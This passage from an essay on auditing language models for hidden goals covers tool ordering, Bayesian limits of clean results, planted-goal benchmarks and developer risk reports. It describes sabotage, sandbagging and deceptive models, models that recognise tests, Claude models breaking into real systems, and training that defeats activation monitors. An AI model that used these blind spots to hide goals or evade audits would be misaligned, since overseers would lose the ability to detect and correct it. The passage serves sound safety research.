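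Auditors would then investigate these models and harmless ones without knowing which are which. If extra copies make a behavior easier to detect, tools that read a single layer should do better on the models with three copies than on those with one, while ordinary chat should work about equally well on both. If documents still produce more detectable behaviors than transcripts when the storage is the same, storage can't fully explain the difference.

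An easier first step would use the existing AuditBench models. Researchers could undo the weight changes in one block of layers at a time and measure how much of the behavior survives. Among the 14 models with the same type of training, they could then check whether behaviors that survive more often are harder to find. With only 14 models, though, the correlation would have to be above about 0.53 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

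### An order for combining tools

AuditBench tested each tool separately, so how well they work together is an open question. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* argues that an auditor can be more confident when methods that work in different ways agree. Agreement justifies more confidence only if the methods also fail in different ways. In the sandbagging game, the deception probes, one-example training and an automated transcript reader all wrongly flagged Baobab, a harmless model. Its double negatives caused the probes' false alarm, and its odd answers caused the transcript reader's.

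The order below puts cheap, broad searches first and leaves the methods that need a specific suspicion until later.

1. Start with ordinary chat on varied topics. It is enough for behaviors that appear in most responses, such as flattery. If an earlier version of the model exists, ask it the same questions, so that quirks both versions share don't waste time.
2. Run scaffolded text completion, user sampling and prefilling, each in a separate investigation. A single investigator with every tool might neglect some and let a noisy one take over, as happened with the Petri summaries.
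3. Use white-box tools to look for ideas that the model's answers didn't suggest. Read several layers, and include any prompts that produced something odd in the first two steps. If an earlier version is available, examine the weight changes too. These tools can reveal a topic that the model avoids in conversation, though the KTO results suggest that concealment training may affect them as well.
4. Pool all the guesses and give them to a new investigator without saying which tool suggested which. This investigator tests each guess on new prompts, both on the suspect model and on harmless models with conspicuous habits like Baobab's. Checking a specific guess is easier than coming up with it, and the harmless models show how often the checks raise false alarms.
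5. For guesses that remain plausible but that no prompt has confirmed, train copies of the suspect model and of a comparison model on a few examples of the suspected behavior. This can work without knowing the trigger or where the model stores the behavior. It comes late because it requires a specific suspicion, and because harmless models can improve with training too.

Ablation and other tests of where a hidden goal is stored should wait until one of these steps has established a behavior to measure. Without such a behavior, an auditor who switches off part of the model cannot tell whether doing so affected the goal.

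## How much a clean audit result supports

An auditor who has worked through these tools and found nothing still has to decide how much less likely a hidden goal has become. The answer depends on the probability of a hidden goal before the audit (the prior), the share of hidden goals the audit would find (its sensitivity) and the share of clean models it would clear (its specificity). Bayes' rule combines them:

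P(goal | clean result) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × specificity]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and an auditing tool flags half of those 100 and 10 percent of the other 900. It then clears 860 models, 50 of which have a hidden goal, so a clean result lowers the probability of a hidden goal only from 10 percent to about 6 percent. The tool flags 140 models, 50 of them correctly, so a flag changes the probability more, raising it to about 36 percent.

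The table gives the probability that remains after a clean result, for tools that clear 90 percent of clean models.

| Sensitivity | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.8% | 8.5% | 45% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Nobody knows the right prior probability that a real model has a hidden goal, so an auditor who reports only a final probability mixes the evidence with a guess. Reporting the audit's sensitivity and specificity is more useful because readers can then apply their own prior.

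### Repeating a search with the same blind spot

A second clean result, from an equally good tool whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, lowers the probability of a hidden goal from 5.8 to 3.3 percent. Running the same tool again usually lowers it less. Suppose the tool can never find 40 of the 100 hidden goals, because no prompt in the audit is relevant to them, and has a 5/6 chance of finding each of the other 60 on each run. It still catches 50 on the first run, on average. If it also raises the same false alarms every time, a second clean run lowers the probability to 4.9 percent, and further clean runs can't lower it below 4.7 percent.

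Anthropic found a similar gap in its search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Repeating it on the same transcripts could not have found a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had missed.

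Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the search, but four is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of such incidents, a search that catches only 47 percent of them would find all four about one time in 20. Claude also would not have reviewed an incident whose transcript showed no sign of internet access.

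A clean result also changes which kinds of hidden goal remain likely. Suppose half of the 100 hidden goals have a single copy and the other half have redundant copies. An auditor who ablates one part at a time might find 80 percent of the single-copy goals but only 5 percent of the redundant ones. After a clean result, the probability that the model has a hidden goal is 6.6 percent, and redundant goals account for more than four fifths of that. More ablations of single parts would then add very little evidence, so the auditor would do better to use a probe or ablate parts in groups.

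### Estimating sensitivity with planted goals

Researchers estimate sensitivity by auditing test models with planted goals and counting how many of the goals they catch. Strong claims require many test models. If a tool clears 90 percent of clean models, it needs a sensitivity of about 92 percent for a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10 percent to 1 percent. Auditors would have to catch 36 planted goals out of 36 to be 95 percent confident that the tool is that sensitive. Lowering the probability to 0.1 percent, with the same confidence, would require catching about 370 planted goals without a miss.

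The planted goals also have to differ from one another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviors. Its 16 runs per model measure how much an investigator's results vary by chance, but they can't show whether a tool would work on a behavior outside those 14.

Developers have far fewer tests of their complete audit process. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes four exercises in which the company tried its audit methods on deliberately misaligned models. The audits succeeded in the earlier exercises but failed in the latest, where they missed a model that adds bugs to code only after it has worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Nobody had trained the model to deny this behavior. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use, which is separate from the audit, did detect the bugs.

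With three successes out of four, the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 19 to 99 percent. Even this range assumes that the four were a random sample of the goals an auditor might face. Only one of these exercises used a trait that Anthropic had put extensive effort into making hard to find. In related work, an automated auditor identified 7 of 10 quirks that researchers had given a model through its system prompt. One of the three it missed was a tendency to put less effort into research, which is easy to mistake for limited ability.

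### Whether the estimate transfers

Even a precise estimate would hold only for goals that resemble the planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow fine-tuning made their AuditBench models easier to audit, and they warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training can create false confidence. Their average success rate was 51 percent for the easiest group of models and 22 percent for the hardest. With a prior of 10 percent and the same specificity as before, a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden goal to 5.7 percent in the first case and 8.8 percent in the second. Nobody knows which kind of planted behavior is most like a goal that arises in ordinary training, or whether any kind is close.

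Natural goals could also be easier to find, since builders of test models often train them to conceal their goals, and a model with a natural goal might never receive such training. The nearest thing to a test used four Claude Sonnet 4 variants that Anthropic made subtly misaligned through realistic versions of its normal training process. Anthropic's automated audit rated all four as less aligned than the comparison models. A brief manual review found deception in all four that would have triggered a major investigation in a real product. But the way Anthropic had trained the four comparison models caused concerning behavior in them too, though the reviewers found less of it. The exercise therefore gives no clear estimate of how often the audit would clear a harmless model.

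Doubt about transfer has much the same effect as a shared blind spot. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that all the tools catch 90 percent of natural goals or only 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so one clean result is as strong evidence as before. But three clean results from separate tools lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10 percent to only 5.3 percent. If the auditor knew that each tool caught half of all goals, three clean results would lower it to 1.9 percent.

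### Goals that appear in few situations

Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, which affects most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only on a narrow and rare set of inputs. It suggests thinking of coherence as the fraction of possible inputs that lead to misaligned computation. If that fraction is f and an audit tries n prompts at random, the chance of never encountering the misalignment is

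(1 − f)ⁿ

An auditor who tries 10,000 random prompts will almost certainly encounter a goal that is active on one input in 1,000, but has a 90 percent chance of missing one that is active on one input in 100,000. A deployed model that answers ten million similar requests would pursue the rarer goal about 100 times. In practice, auditors choose prompts deliberately, and a good guess about where a goal is active can help more than thousands of extra prompts.

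Tests of Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, show how much an audit's result can depend on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. At that rate, ten runs would reveal the behavior about 90 percent of the time, so an auditor would need only a small sample, but would have to think of testing this setting. Such behavior doesn't require a hidden goal, but an audit could also miss a hidden goal tied to a setting it didn't test.

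Anthropic therefore treats its audits as better evidence against coherent misalignment than against context-dependent misalignment. For the latter, it relies more on monitoring the model's use inside the company. It considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, partly because a goal that is active almost everywhere is more likely to be active when a good opportunity for harm arises. But such a goal is also more likely to have appeared during training, where penalties for bad behavior could have taught the model to hide it.

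### Nanda's argument against confident claims of absence

In May 2025, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the self-repair experiments on ordinary text, argued that interpretability (research on what happens inside neural networks) will not reliably find deception in superintelligent systems. He was responding to the argument, which he had once accepted, that auditors should trust a model's internal computations rather than its outputs, because a deceptive model can produce any output but its computations would be much harder to fake.

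Nanda objected that white-box tools have serious errors of their own. Superposition can spread a feature across many neurons, sparse autoencoders miss things, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Researchers also have no ground truth to compare their explanations with. Models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of messy rules and special cases. He guessed that deception would be in the clean part but couldn't be sure. It is unclear whether ruling out deception would require understanding 99 percent of a model or 99.99 percent. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, and thought an auditor could learn little from failing to show it.

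By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he didn't expect black-box methods to reach that level either. He recommended combining several imperfect defenses. For example, a probe that takes little compute could flag suspicious activity for a slower check. A tool no more accurate than the others would still help if it made different mistakes.

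Demonstrating that an audit tool catches more than 99 percent of hidden goals would take hundreds of varied test models with planted goals, and a reason to think the result transfers to natural ones. A clean result from a less sensitive tool can still be useful. If the tool caught 90 percent of natural goals, a clean result would lower a 10 percent prior probability of a hidden goal to 1.2 percent, which could matter a great deal to a decision about releasing a model.

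One reply to Nanda is that auditors may not need to understand the whole model. If they understood 99.9 percent of it, they could run only that part, and a deceptive mechanism in the remainder would have no effect. Current explanations, such as the sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4, fall far short of that level. Nanda also objected that an autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information nobody has explained, for instance in the exact strength of each feature.

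A stronger reply is that questioning a model about its goals may work better in experiments than on real products. Companies put much more effort into making a product's answers look friendly than researchers do for a test model, so a product's internals could be more revealing than its answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a related reason why Anthropic considers white-box monitoring more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes don't make any white-box tool more accurate, but they make it riskier to rely on reading what models write, so the mix of defenses that Nanda recommends may need more white-box tools than he expected.

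Nanda's team has moved toward narrower aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he wrote with seven colleagues, describes a shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Lindsey reports a similar change of priorities at Anthropic.

Developers can also train a model so that monitors of its internal activations fail. A tool's success on models without such training would then be a poor guide to how often it detects hidden goals in a model trained this way.

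### Clean results for deployed models

Anthropic's public risk reports show how a developer argues from clean results. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe as very low, though not fully negligible. The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview rated it very low but higher than for earlier models, and by August the rating had risen to "low".

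Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting most of a model's behavior is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, a review of the training process, and the alignment assessment. Two of the claims are that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", so each is weaker than the conclusion. Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

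The four kinds of evidence may not be independent, because much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight. If they were good at it, past models could have seemed harmless and the audit could have come out clean despite a hidden goal. If each kind of evidence halved the odds of misalignment, for example, all four would divide the odds by 16 if they were independent. But with a 10 percent chance that a misaligned model could evade all four, they would divide the odds by only about 6. Anthropic says the report's main limitations include the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that they recognize tests, and that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find than expected.

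METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

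This agreement is about the risk of catastrophe, not about whether the models have hidden goals. A model can have a hidden goal but be too weak to cause a catastrophe with it. The reassurance from limited capabilities also shrinks as models become more capable, even if the audits stay equally clean. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact parts, though it made no redactions.

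These arguments rely only modestly on white-box evidence. The April report says that Anthropic is "further reassured" by a limited amount of white-box investigation of recent models. The report quotes the Mythos Preview system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests) on one experiment, which addressed the worry that a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. The researchers suppressed internal directions related to that recognition and repeated the behavioral tests. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited.

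That is some evidence that the good behavior didn't depend on the model recognizing a test. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably reveal this kind of misalignment if it existed, and it didn't use the method in its most realistic test setups. As with any ablation, the suppression could also be incomplete. If the model represents "this is a test" in several places, suppressing the known directions could leave it just as able to act on the information. An auditor would need to plant a goal that affects behavior only when the model detects no test, and check that the suppression brings it out.

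The same system card also describes using white-box tools to examine known misbehavior. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card's findings, reports that features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during episodes when the model acted recklessly. Explaining a transcript the researchers already had is easier than showing that no such episode will occur.

Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If an auditor's prompts resemble those contexts, a clean result may reflect training that has no effect elsewhere. The auditor should report results separately for prompts that resemble the alignment training and prompts that don't. A developer could help by telling outside auditors what that training covered.

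### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge a clean result only if they know what the audit could have found. A report should therefore include:

- the places the auditors read, meaning the layers, the positions in the text and the prompts, along with the data used to train each probe or dictionary
- the interventions they tried, including which parts they switched off together, what they put in place of the missing outputs, and whether later parts compensated
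- the audit's sensitivity on planted goals, with the number of distinct goals, how the researchers planted and concealed them, whether any had redundant copies, and how often the same procedure raised alarms on harmless models
- what they did not test, such as long sessions, memory files, other languages, or goals that an earlier version used for comparison may already have had

A clean audit result supports conclusions only about the kinds of goals the audit has been shown to catch. Suppose auditors caught 27 of 30 varied planted goals, each active on at least one in 100 of the audit's prompts, and then found nothing in the model they were hired to examine. They could report that the model probably has no goal of that kind. They would have little evidence about a goal that becomes active only after several sessions with the same memory file.
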